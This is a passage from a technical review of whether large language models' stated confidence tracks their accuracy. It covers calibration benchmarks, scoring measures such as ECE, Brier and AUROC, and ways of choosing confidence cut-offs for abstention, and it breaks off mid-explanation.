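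The decisions were nonetheless poor because the models overstated their chances of success, which shows that a choice can be rational given a model's stated beliefs even when those beliefs are wrong. GPT 4.1 hardly changed its behaviour after repeated failures and roughly broke even. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts and earned more, although it got no better at telling which tasks it could do.

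Barkan and colleagues show that choices fit the stated confidence, but this doesn't establish that high confidence predicts a rational choice, which is the relation examined in the Bini regressions. Their template also puts the confidence immediately before the decision, on the same line, so some of the consistency may come from the model writing a decision to match the number it has just produced.

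*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports a less favourable result from an experiment that varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0 to 100 and let models abstain. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and abstaining earns nothing, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and about 99% for a penalty of 100. On a benchmark of very hard questions, the models hardly changed how often they abstained as the penalty rose. They scored far lower than a simple rule that used their own stated confidence to decide when to abstain.

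The two findings may be compatible. The contracts always had the same stakes, so a model could succeed by using a fixed confidence threshold. The penalty experiment required the threshold to change with the stakes. Models may have learned to act on their confidence in a rough way without adjusting for the size of the penalty for an error. In that case, stated confidence is more useful as an input to a developer's own decision rule than as evidence that the model made a good decision.

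*Rationality Check!* (2025) measures a model's overconfidence by comparing its self-rated confidence with its test score. It measures economic rationality with separate questions on risk, time and biases such as sunk costs, but it does not use overconfidence to predict economic rationality.

Evidence on deliberation comes from comparing models or settings, without asking a model to label its reasoning. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) studied risky choices by 20 models and found that reasoning models tended to choose rationally and to be unaffected by whether a prospect was presented as a gain or a loss. Conversational models were much less rational and more sensitive to this framing. The study defined a rational choice as one that maximises the expected payoff, and by that standard the two options in the lottery pair would tie. The result supports the idea that some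 kinds of training for explicit reasoning improve choices, but a difference between models is not evidence that a model's label for its own reasoning separates its better answers from its worse ones.

More reasoning does not always help, either. Sun and colleagues gave 12 models choices between a standard and a premium product, adding cues about the shopping situation meant to leave the products' value unchanged. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the cue suggested a treat as when it suggested a practical purchase. The researchers also ran four Qwen 3 models in thinking mode, and written reasoning did not reliably reduce this sensitivity to cues and sometimes increased it. An "analytical" label on such an answer, even if accurate, would be weak evidence that the choice was stable.

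*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) varies deliberation directly, giving models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 thinking budgets from zero to 8,000 tokens and measuring six biases at each level. Adding the Bini template to such an experiment would show whether models choose the analytical label more often when they have deliberated longer, and whether the label predicts rational answers when the budget is held fixed.

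## Benchmark studies of stated confidence and correctness

Bini and colleagues had to choose a standard of rationality before they could score any answers. Questions with known right answers don't require that choice, and researchers have used them to test stated confidence on far more models. None of the benchmark studies described here asked a model for its reasoning type, so they are evidence only about stated confidence and correctness.

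### ConfidenceBench

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests commercial models on 200 four-option questions, written for the benchmark and kept private so that no model could have seen them in training. Fifty are about physical situations, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in the bottom. Fifty are calculations in which a small slip leads to a plausible wrong option. Fifty ask for an exact word from a well-known book, such as the fifth word of a chapter of a Harry Potter novel. The last fifty ask about facts that a model should have no way of knowing, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

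The models were prompted to give a letter and a whole-number confidence from 0 to 100, and were told that 25 means a random guess. Fifteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered every question three times. One human volunteer answered them once, with internet access and a minute per question. The table gives ten of the sixteen results. Its last column is the Brier score that a respondent would get by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question.

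| Respondent | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | Brier from always stating own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.110 | 0.183 | 0.207 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
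| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The researchers compare each score with 0.1875, the expected score for someone who guesses at random and always states 25% confidence (0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25²). Five of the fifteen models did worse than this, although all five were right more than twice as often as a random guesser.

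Part of the reason is overconfidence. A model that is right 70% of the time and always says 95% scores 0.27. But the comparison also favors the guesser, whose results are fairly predictable because it is wrong three times in four. A model that always states its overall accuracy *a* as its confidence scores *a*(1 − *a*), the uncertainty term in Murphy's decomposition. This is above the guesser's 0.1875 for any accuracy between 25% and 75%, so a model in that range can beat the guesser only if its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

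The last column is therefore a fairer comparison. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash score worse than 0.1875 but better than their own figures in that column, so their confidence carried some information. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 scored about the same as they would have with a well-chosen constant. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have done much better with a constant. Nearly all its stated values were either around 25% or between 80% and 100%, and they had little relation to how often it was right.

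Of the joint leaders, Claude Opus 4.6 had a Brier score 44% below its figure in the same column, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's was only 28% below, because more of Gemini's good score came from being right more often. The volunteer's score was 50% below. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right about as often as the volunteer but had a much worse Brier score. There was only one volunteer, though, and the two leading models beat that person's Brier score by just 0.002, which is less than the variation between the models' own runs.

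The mix of questions probably makes it easier for every respondent to match confidence to correctness. Most models got nearly all the calculations right, and they usually gave 25% confidence on the unknowable questions. A model could choose a suitable confidence level just by recognising the type of question, without any insight into a particular answer. The models also picked the correct option on the unknowable questions far more than 25% of the time, which suggests that the options contained clues to the answers.

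Refusals also complicate the scores. The researchers count a refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence, so that models can't improve their scores by declining hard questions. GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of the time, and across all models, most refusals of the word questions were about copyright. Assigning 25% confidence to these refusals treats them as if the model had said it didn't know the answer.

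Larger models generally had better Brier scores than smaller ones of the same generation, though there were exceptions. For example, GPT-5 at low reasoning effort (0.141) did slightly worse than the smaller GPT-5 Mini (0.131). Newer models were not reliably better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, among the most recent in the study, came last.

### Overconfidence on hard questions, underconfidence on easy ones

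In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) preregistered their study, committing in advance to a set of analyses. They tested five reasoning models, including GPT-o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and six ordinary chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 3, all of which are now old. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

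The gap is 9 points overall but varies widely across the six question sets. The figures below are averages over the eleven models, calculated from each model's published results.

| Question set | Task | Stated confidence | Accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a law school entrance test | 84.0% | 58.6% | +25 |
| HaluEval | Rate a supplied answer, false about half the time | 68.9% | 52.1% | +17 |
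| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 92.4% | 82.0% | +10 |
| LifeEval | Estimate a person's age at death | 60.6% | 53.4% | +7 |
| SciQ | Science trivia | 91.0% | 96.2% | −5 |
| SAT-EN | Questions on a reading passage | 82.0% | 94.4% | −12 |

An unweighted average of the six rows gives 80% confidence and 73% accuracy, so the headline figures depend on how the sets are weighted. In HaluEval, unlike the other sets, "accuracy" is just the share of supplied answers that were true.

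The logic puzzles show that difficulty depends on the model as well as the question. Four models (GPT-o3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash) got at least 95% of them right and stated 94% confidence on average. The other seven got 37% right and stated 78% confidence. The two groups therefore differ by 59 points in accuracy but only 16 in confidence. These figures cover only the 86 of the 230 puzzles that every model answered in a usable form.

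Psychologists have known this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues favour the explanation that difficulty lowers accuracy directly but lowers confidence only as far as the respondent notices it, which requires no vanity or other motive. If confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, it will fall too little on hard questions and rise too little on easy ones. The limits of the scale also contribute, because a model that gets 97% of a test right can't be overconfident by more than 3 points on average.

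Comparing question sets leaves open whether difficulty causes the gap or something else about the sets does. Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to vary difficulty while keeping the task the same. Each question gives a person's sex and an age that the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official US life tables then give the actual probability:

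$$p=\sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r}S_i\,q_i$$

Here *k* is the guess and *r* is the number of years allowed on either side. $S_i$ is the chance that such a person lives to age *i*, and $q_i$ is the chance that someone who reaches age *i* dies at that age. LifeEval compares the model's confidence with a known probability, while most benchmarks can compare it only with a right or wrong outcome. LifeEval therefore also partly tests whether the model's belief is rational.

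When a guess could be off by up to one year, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2%, while the actual probability of success was 9.6%. With a margin of twenty years, they stated 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%. On a straight line through these two results, stated confidence rises by about 0.56 percentage points for each percentage point of actual probability, and the two are equal at about 66%. The guesses themselves were good, with an average probability of success of 53%, compared with 57% for the best possible guesses.

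The question states how many years are allowed, which indicates how hard it is, but some models' confidence barely changed with difficulty. The researchers measured this by regressing overconfidence on difficulty, defined as one minus the highest probability of being correct that any guess could achieve. For a model that guesses well, a slope of 1 means that its confidence does not respond to difficulty, and a slope of 0 means that it responds fully. The slope was 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3 and 0.053 for DeepSeek-R1, and it averaged 0.73 for chat models and 0.17 for reasoning models.

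Some of the good results may come from memory, since the life tables are public. Michael and colleagues used another model to check the written reasoning for signs of this, and found strong evidence in about 71% of replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from GPT-o3. The hard-easy effect remained in the replies with no such evidence, but there were only 35 to 45 of these for each of the three models. Claude Sonnet 3.7 is a better test case because 692 of its replies showed no signs of memorised tables. Its slope on those replies was still only 0.18.

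### How accuracy affects each measure

A more accurate model can look better at judging its own answers without being better at it. Suppose a model states 0.95 confidence for 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, and 0.70 for the rest. It takes four tests of different difficulty and distinguishes right answers from wrong ones equally well on each.

| | Very easy | Easy | Medium | Hard |
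|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98% | 90% | 60% | 30% |
| Average stated confidence | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| ECE | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Brier score | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Brier from always stating the accuracy | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| AUROC | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Share right among answers at 0.95 | 99% | 93% | 69% | 39% |

The model is slightly underconfident on the very easy test, almost perfectly calibrated on the easy one and badly overconfident on the other two. Only its accuracy differs between the tests. Similarly, if two models take the same test and both use high confidence values, the more accurate model will usually have a lower ECE and a lower Brier score, even if its confidence is no better for telling its errors from its correct answers.

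AUROC doesn't change with accuracy in this example, but mixing very easy and very hard questions raises it, as in the simulation by Xia and colleagues. It also becomes unreliable when a model makes few mistakes. A model that gets 97% of SciQ right makes about 30 errors on the 995 questions that Michael and colleagues kept, so its AUROC depends heavily on its confidence in those 30 wrong answers.

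The last row matters most to a developer who shows users only high-confidence answers. Its value falls from 99% to 39% with no change in AUROC, so a good AUROC alone does not justify trusting the answers that pass the confidence filter.

### Five older models compared with people

*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses about 10,000 yes-or-no questions designed to require reasoning rather than simple recall. A program generated the questions by applying logical rules to facts from Wikidata, a structured database linked to Wikipedia. One rule negates a fact to produce a false statement.

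The five models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, o1, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, all from 2024 or earlier. Four of them stated 94% or 95% confidence on average, and Llama 3.1 stated 86%. Their accuracy varied far more, from 35% for GPT-3.5 to 73% for o1. They therefore overstated their accuracy by 22 points (o1) to 59 points (GPT-3.5). GPT-3.5 did worse than a coin flip would on yes-or-no questions, so many of the questions must have consistently led it to the wrong answer.

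People judged their own accuracy much better. Online participants answered questions from a subset of 2,000 and were right 66% of the time, with an average confidence of 70%. They were overconfident at the top of the scale, where answers they called certain were right 81% of the time. But they used the whole scale. They rated their chances as 50:50 on nearly 35% of answers, and 54% of those were right.

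The models' stated confidence fell within a narrow range. When GPT-4o or o1 stated 10 points less confidence, its accuracy was about 26 to 28 points lower, compared with about 5 points lower for people. Sun, Li and colleagues interpret the models' steep drop in accuracy as a strong Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people who know least to overrate themselves most, because the models' overconfidence grows as their confidence falls.

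The numbers could also mean that a small drop in such a model's confidence is a serious warning. But the signal would be weak even after rescaling, because confidence explained only about 7% of the variation in whether these two models were right.

In a second experiment, participants answered a question, saw the answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, and could then revise their own. Seeing the model's reply raised their accuracy by roughly 6 to 7 points. It also raised their overconfidence, by 4.2 points if they saw only the answer and by 7.6 points if they also saw the model's stated confidence. Because adding the confidence brought no significant further gain in accuracy, showing it to users did harm, at least with models this overconfident.

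Newer models have been better calibrated on some tests. GPT-5 at standard effort had an ECE of 0.067 on ConfidenceBench. However, ConfidenceBench uses different questions, and GPT-5 got 77% of them right. To find out whether overconfidence has shrunk, researchers need to test newer models on questions that those models often get wrong.

### Newer models on very hard questions

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions that academic experts wrote to be too hard for the models of 2024. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard ranks models by accuracy and reports a calibration error based on their stated confidence. This error resembles ECE but takes the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, which gives large gaps more weight.

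In August 2025, the most accurate model on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* page got 25% right and had a calibration error of 50 points. By late November 2026, the leader got 55% right and had an error of 39. The gain in accuracy could account for the whole drop in calibration error, without any improvement in self-judgement. A model that always stated 100% confidence would have a calibration error equal to its share of wrong answers, which is 75 points at the earlier leader's accuracy and 45 at the later leader's. The leaders' actual errors were 67% and 86% of those values.

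Comparing models with nearly equal accuracy avoids this problem. The second and third models in the November table both got about 46% right, but their calibration errors were 20 and 51 points. An error of 51 is close to what a model would get by always claiming to be certain. Even among recent models, some state much more realistic confidence than others with similar accuracy.

Errors in the answer key make these gaps look larger, because some confident right answers are marked wrong. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* cites an investigation by FutureHouse, a research organisation, which suggested that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. But these errors affect every model, so they are unlikely to explain a 31-point difference between two models with the same accuracy. Stated confidence may also fall as questions get harder. Scale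 AI found that OpenAI's reasoning models stated lower average confidence on this exam than on grade-school mathematics.

ConfidenceBench and the study by Michael and colleagues do not cover the current generation of models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's abilities and risks, includes results on factual questions that the model had to answer from memory. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

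Abstention gives less information than a stated percentage, because it shows only whether the model's confidence fell below its own threshold for answering. A lower threshold would produce more right answers and more wrong ones, even if the model had become no better or worse at recognising its errors.

In the most recent detailed study, *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in August 2026 to list 100 open problems in geometric analysis that, by its own estimate, it had at least a 50% chance of solving. The model gave a probability for each problem before attempting any of them, which *Position* (2026) calls question-conditioned calibration, whereas the other benchmarks collect confidence along with an answer. It then worked on the problems until September 1. The researchers verified its solutions with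 Lean, a program that checks proofs, and an audit removed 13 problems that were already solved or badly stated.

On the remaining 87 problems, the model's average forecast was 62%, but it solved nine (10%). Its ECE was 0.513 and its Brier score was 0.351. A constant forecast of 50% would have had a Brier score of 0.25, and a constant forecast of 10% would have had one of about 0.09.

Ranking the problems by the model's confidence was more useful, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 problems on which its confidence was 75% or higher, and five of the other 70. Khaitan and colleagues conclude that its confidence can help mathematicians decide which problems to try first, but not judge how likely they are to succeed.

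Even the ranking result is uncertain because it depends on nine successes. A standard error formula for AUROC gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.52 to 0.91. The real uncertainty is larger because two of the nine successes came from one argument and three from another.

The overconfidence is too large to be chance, but the way the model chose the problems probably exaggerated it. A model that picks the problems it rates most highly tends to pick those whose difficulty it has most underestimated. The gap might have been smaller if someone else had chosen the problems.

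### From a benchmark to a new task

Benchmark results are averages over particular questions. They can show that one model's stated confidence was more reliable than another's on those questions, especially if the two models were about equally accurate. They are much weaker evidence of how often the same model will be right when it states 90% confidence about a contract or a patient's notes.

How closely a model's stated confidence matches the proportion of correct answers depends on the task. In the study by Michael and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 stated 83% confidence on the reading questions and got 99% right. On HaluEval, it stated 96% confidence when only 52% of the supplied answers were true. Raising its stated confidence by 16 points to correct for the gap on the reading questions would have widened the gap on HaluEval.

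Claude Opus 4.6 tied for the best Brier score on ConfidenceBench and was somewhat underconfident in all four categories. But on Humanity's Last Exam, it answered 34% of questions correctly, with a calibration error of 46 points. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite a 2026 clinical benchmark by Testoni and Calixto as further evidence that calibration varies considerably between domains.

A developer therefore needs to compare stated confidence with accuracy on the intended task, using a fair number of answers at each confidence level. If 80 of 100 answers given with 90% confidence are correct, the 95% margin of error on the measured accuracy is still about 8 percentage points either way. The developer also needs to repeat the check when the questions become harder, since accuracy will probably fall faster than stated confidence.

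## Where to set the cut-off for high confidence

A developer who knows how stated confidence relates to accuracy on a task still has to decide which answers count as high-confidence. The cut-off can be a fixed number, the median confidence in the sample, a value based on how harmful errors would be, or a value that reached a target accuracy on other questions. Small differences in the definition can change the classification of many answers, because models state so few different confidence values.

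### Two readings of one cut-off

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 75 right and uses three confidence values.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 45 | 38 | 84% |
| 0.90 | 35 | 26 | 74% |
| 0.80 | 20 | 11 | 55% |

The median stated confidence is 0.90, and 35 answers have exactly that value, so it matters whether the cut-off includes them. Defining high confidence as "above 0.9" keeps 45 answers, of which 84% are right. Defining it as "at least 0.9" keeps 80 answers, of which 80% are right.

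Every cut-off trades accuracy against coverage, the share of questions the model answers. A developer can compare the options by plotting accuracy against coverage for every possible cut-off. Here there are only three points: 75% accuracy at full coverage, 80% at 80% coverage and 84% at 45% coverage. No cut-off gives 90% accuracy. Raising accuracy from 75% to 84% also discards 37 of the 75 right answers per 100 questions.

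A fixed cut-off such as 0.9 is easy to report, but the accuracy of answers above it varies with the model and the task. A median cut-off labels roughly half the answers high-confidence whether the model is usually right or usually wrong, though the share may be smaller if many answers are tied at the median. The study of economic choices counted answers as high-confidence if they were above 0.9, the median across all twelve models, so an answer's label depended partly on which other models were in the sample.

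### How tightly the numbers cluster

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100 on questions about general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its responses, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 available numbers.

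GPT-5.2 gave a confidence of 95 on 42% of questions and was right on 85% of those. Raising the cut-off from 95 to 96 would discard all of those answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. Because 100 is the highest possible cut-off, a developer who needed 90% accuracy could not get it by filtering on Gemini's confidence.

Gemini's overall accuracy was 78%, so even the strictest cut-off would have raised accuracy by only one percentage point. Dai and Wang report an AUROC of 0.79 for the same model, which is hard to reconcile with the shares above, since they allow at most about 0.57. Averaging over three datasets may explain some of the discrepancy.

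Small models' answers can cluster even more at high confidence. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) tested seven open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on 524 trivia questions. On average, 91.7% of their answers came with a confidence of 95 or more, with individual models ranging from 72% to 97%. AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.68, so the few lower values carried some information, but a cut-off can do little to separate right answers from wrong ones when nine in ten have nearly the same confidence. Offering ten phrases instead of numbers did not help. Under that prompt, accuracy fell below 5% in five of the seven models, probably because the prompt told them to classify their confidence but never clearly asked for an answer.

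A coarser scale may help a little. Dai and Wang compared five scales, from 0–5 to 0–100, using a measure called meta-*d*′. If *H* is the share of right answers above a cut-off and *F* the share of wrong answers above it, then in their formulation

$$\text{meta-}d'=\Phi^{-1}(H)-\Phi^{-1}(F)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A value of zero means that the cut-off separates nothing. All six models, and a seventh added as a check, scored highest on the 0–20 scale. The gains over 0–100 were modest, between 0.03 and 0.12 on scores of about 1.2 to 1.9.

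The measure needs a cut-off, and Dai and Wang used 0.9 and 0.95 after converting every scale to run from 0 to 1. On the 0–5 scale, only a reply of 5 is above either cut-off, which may partly explain why that scale did worst. The choice of cut-off also affects their test of a 60–100 scale, on which meta-*d*′ fell for every model. If a model keeps answering 95, its converted score is 0.95 on the usual 0–100 scale but only 0.875 on the new one, which is below both cut-offs. Anyone who changes the scale therefore has to set the cut-off again.

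### A cut-off from the cost of errors

A wrong film recommendation costs less than a wrong drug dose, so the two uses need different cut-offs. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper from OpenAI, propose a scoring rule that makes the connection exact. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the answer has probability *q* of being right, the expected score from giving it is

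$$q-(1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{q-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when *q* is greater than *t*, so answering is worthwhile only above that threshold. An error loses 1 point at *t* = 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9, where it takes nine right answers to make up for one wrong one. C. K. Chow published the corresponding rule for automatic recognition systems in 1970.

Abstaining is often not free, because someone else then has to answer the question. If a right answer earns 1, an error costs *c* and passing the question to a person costs *h*, the model should answer when

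$$q>\frac{c-h}{1+c}$$

With an error cost of 9, the threshold is 0.9 if the person's time costs nothing and 0.8 if it costs 1 point.

In both formulas, *q* is the real chance that the answer is right, which may be far from the stated confidence. The table shows the scoring rule applied to the 100 answers above.

| Cost of an error | Threshold *t* | Answer all 100 | "At least 0.9" | "Above 0.9" | Answer none |
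|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50 | 48 | 31 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0 | 16 | 17 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −150 | −80 | −25 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.75, a developer who took the stated numbers literally would accept every answer, since the lowest is 0.80, and would score 0 instead of 17. At 0.9, the same developer would keep the 45 answers at 0.95 and lose 25 points, when it would be better to answer nothing. Comparing the threshold *t* with the measured accuracies of 84%, 74% and 55% avoids both mistakes. The penalty for a wrong answer determines how accurate an answer has to be, and only past results can show which stated values are that accurate.

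### A cut-off from held-out questions

To find those values, a developer sets aside questions with known answers, tries each cut-off on them, and takes the lowest one at which the accepted answers reach a target accuracy. With a target of 80%, the cut-off in the example would be "at least 0.9".

This method can accept answers that the cost rule would reject. Only 74% of the 35 answers at 0.90 are right, but the method accepts them because the more accurate answers at 0.95 raise the average to 80%. With *t* = 0.8, an error loses 4 points, and these 35 answers lose 10 points in total. A target for average accuracy suits a developer who has promised users a certain error rate. If each error carries a penalty, the developer should check the accuracy at each confidence value separately.

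The accuracy measured above a cut-off also depends partly on luck. If 38 of 45 accepted answers are right, the 95% interval for the true accuracy runs from about 71% to 92%. Choosing the cut-off that did best on the sample adds to the problem, because some cut-offs will do well by chance. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) notes that a threshold picked directly comes with no guarantee about the answers it accepts. Good calibration does not solve this, because the risk from choosing a threshold on limited data is a separate statistical question, as *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

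The usual solution is to require a cautious upper estimate of the error rate, rather than the observed rate, to meet the target. Wang and colleagues applied this requirement to half of their questions, chose the lowest threshold that met it, and tested that threshold on the other half. If no threshold met the requirement, the model answered no questions.

This caution takes a lot of data. To be 95% sure that accuracy is at least 90% at a single cut-off, a developer needs 29 accepted answers without an error, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. *I-CALM* (2026) considers 101 candidate cut-offs and corrects for the greater chance that one passes by luck. Dividing the 5% risk equally among 101 candidates raises the requirement to 73 error-free answers. *I-CALM* chose cut-offs for GPT-5 mini on a fifth of a set of factual questions, and the error rates on the other four fifths were all below their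 targets. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) used a similar method for individual claims in long texts. Over 100 repetitions with fresh samples, the error rates stayed close to the target.

These successes depend on the new questions resembling the old ones. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested what happens when they don't, using twelve versions of four small open models. Each model judged whether its own answer was correct by choosing between two lettered options, and Moon computed a probability of "correct" from the probabilities of the two letters. Moon measured how this probability related to accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied the result to PopQA, which covers obscure subjects as well as famous ones. At *t* = 0.75, the filter accepted 29% of the answers and scored worse than answering nothing. When Moon went from PopQA to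 TriviaQA instead, the filter was too cautious. This probability is not stated confidence, but the same risk applies to stated confidence. A change of prompt can also shift all of a model's stated numbers and so invalidate a cut-off.

### Telling the model the threshold

Kalai and colleagues mainly propose putting the threshold in the prompt. The model is instructed to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, to abstain otherwise, and is told how errors are scored. It then doesn't need to give a separate confidence number.

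Kalai, Nachum and colleagues' follow-up in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), tried this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 factual questions. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, as they should. But when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, all four had negative scores and would have done better by never answering.

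Moon's smaller models did not follow the threshold. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 reduced abstention by 5.5 percentage points. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention at *t* = 0.75 from 20% to 91%. The models were responding to the explicit option to abstain rather than to the threshold, since with that line in place, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than 1 point. When Moon instead applied the threshold outside the model, to recalibrated probabilities, the share of questions answered fell from 46% to 17% to 4% as *t* rose from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.9.

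Training can make a model respond to the confidence target in its prompt. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, explain why an earlier attempt failed. The training method sampled a group of replies to each question and divided their rewards by the spread within the group. When a group contained only two outcomes, such as right and wrong, this division cancelled out the size of the penalty, so a target of 0.9 produced the same training signal as one of 0.5. He and colleagues removed the division and kept the largest penalties from dominating training. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions their 4-billion-parameter model declined to answer rose from about 19% to about 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%.

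That is a clear response to the target, but 81% is well short of 90%. For most models, a developer is better off collecting the confidence and applying the cut-off separately. The developer can then also change the cut-off without asking the questions again.

### Checking whether the cut-off separates anything

Before choosing a cut-off, it is worth checking that confidence differs between right and wrong answers at all. Cacioli (2026), in *Screen Before You Interpret*, proposes a test modelled on the validity scales of personality questionnaires, which catch people who tick "true" for everything. It uses two rates:

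$$L=\frac{\text{wrong answers with high confidence}}{\text{all wrong answers}},\qquad F_p=\frac{\text{right answers with low confidence}}{\text{all right answers}}$$

An *L* of 0.95 or more means the model is confident about nearly all its errors. An $F_p$ of 0.5 or more means a filter would throw away at least half the right answers. Either result makes the signal Invalid if there is enough data to be sure of it. A signal is also Invalid if confidence is reliably higher on wrong answers than on right ones. It is Valid only if $1-L-F_p$ is reliably above zero. A signal that is neither Valid nor Invalid is Indeterminate.

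In the example, "above 0.9" gives an *L* of 0.28 and an $F_p$ of 0.49, while "at least 0.9" gives an *L* of 0.64 and an $F_p$ of 0.15. The first definition discards so many right answers that it nearly fails, and the second accepts many more wrong answers.

Cacioli applied the screen to 20 frontier models, which answered 452 two-option questions and chose after each one whether to keep or withdraw the answer. Fifteen models were Valid, four Indeterminate and one Invalid. The Invalid model, DeepSeek-R1, withdrew 95% of its correct answers. Two of the Indeterminate models kept about 96% of their wrong answers, but they made only 24 and 27 errors, and the screen needs at least 35 to confirm such a pattern. Many of the verdicts changed when Cacioli repeated the screen on random halves of the questions. Only 6 of the 20 models got the same verdict at least 90% of the time.

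Because keeping or withdrawing an answer is a yes-or-no choice, Cacioli also screened stated confidence from 0 to 100, using 33 models and up to 1,500 multiple-choice questions each. With the cut-off at 50, 24 of the 33 models were Invalid because almost every answer, right or wrong, had a stated confidence above 50. With cut-offs between 90 and 95, 28 or 29 were Valid. At 100, most were Invalid again because most right answers had a confidence below 100. Using the median as the cut-off was even worse, because 31 models were Valid if ties at the median counted as high, but 28 were Invalid if they counted as low.

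The study of seven small models classed all seven as Invalid, but it used an earlier version of the screen with a cut-off of 50. Because the screen's results depend on the cut-off, the high share of answers given with confidence of 95 or above is firmer evidence of a problem than those verdicts.

A model can pass the screen even when its stated confidence predicts correctness barely better than chance. Gemma 3 12B was Valid at a cut-off of 95 with an AUROC of only 0.505. A model that passes with one way of asking for confidence also may not pass with another. Across the 20 models, how well the choice to keep or withdraw an answer tracked correctness had almost no correlation (−0.07) with how well stated confidence ranked answers. A developer therefore needs to screen the same kind of signal, at the same cut-off, that the finished system will use.

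### Finer scores from the digits' probabilities

When a model's stated confidence clusters at a few values, a developer has only a few cut-offs to choose from. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had Qwen3-32B label film reviews as positive or negative. The model used only eight confidence values, and more than half of its answers were at 95. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of answers gave 97.9% accuracy on the rest. The next available cut-off rejected 39.7% and gave 98.7%, so a developer who needed at least 98% would have to reject another 16% of all the answers.

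Their solution uses the probabilities behind the digits. When a model writes "95", it has also given some probability to other digits in each position. The new score is the average over these possibilities:

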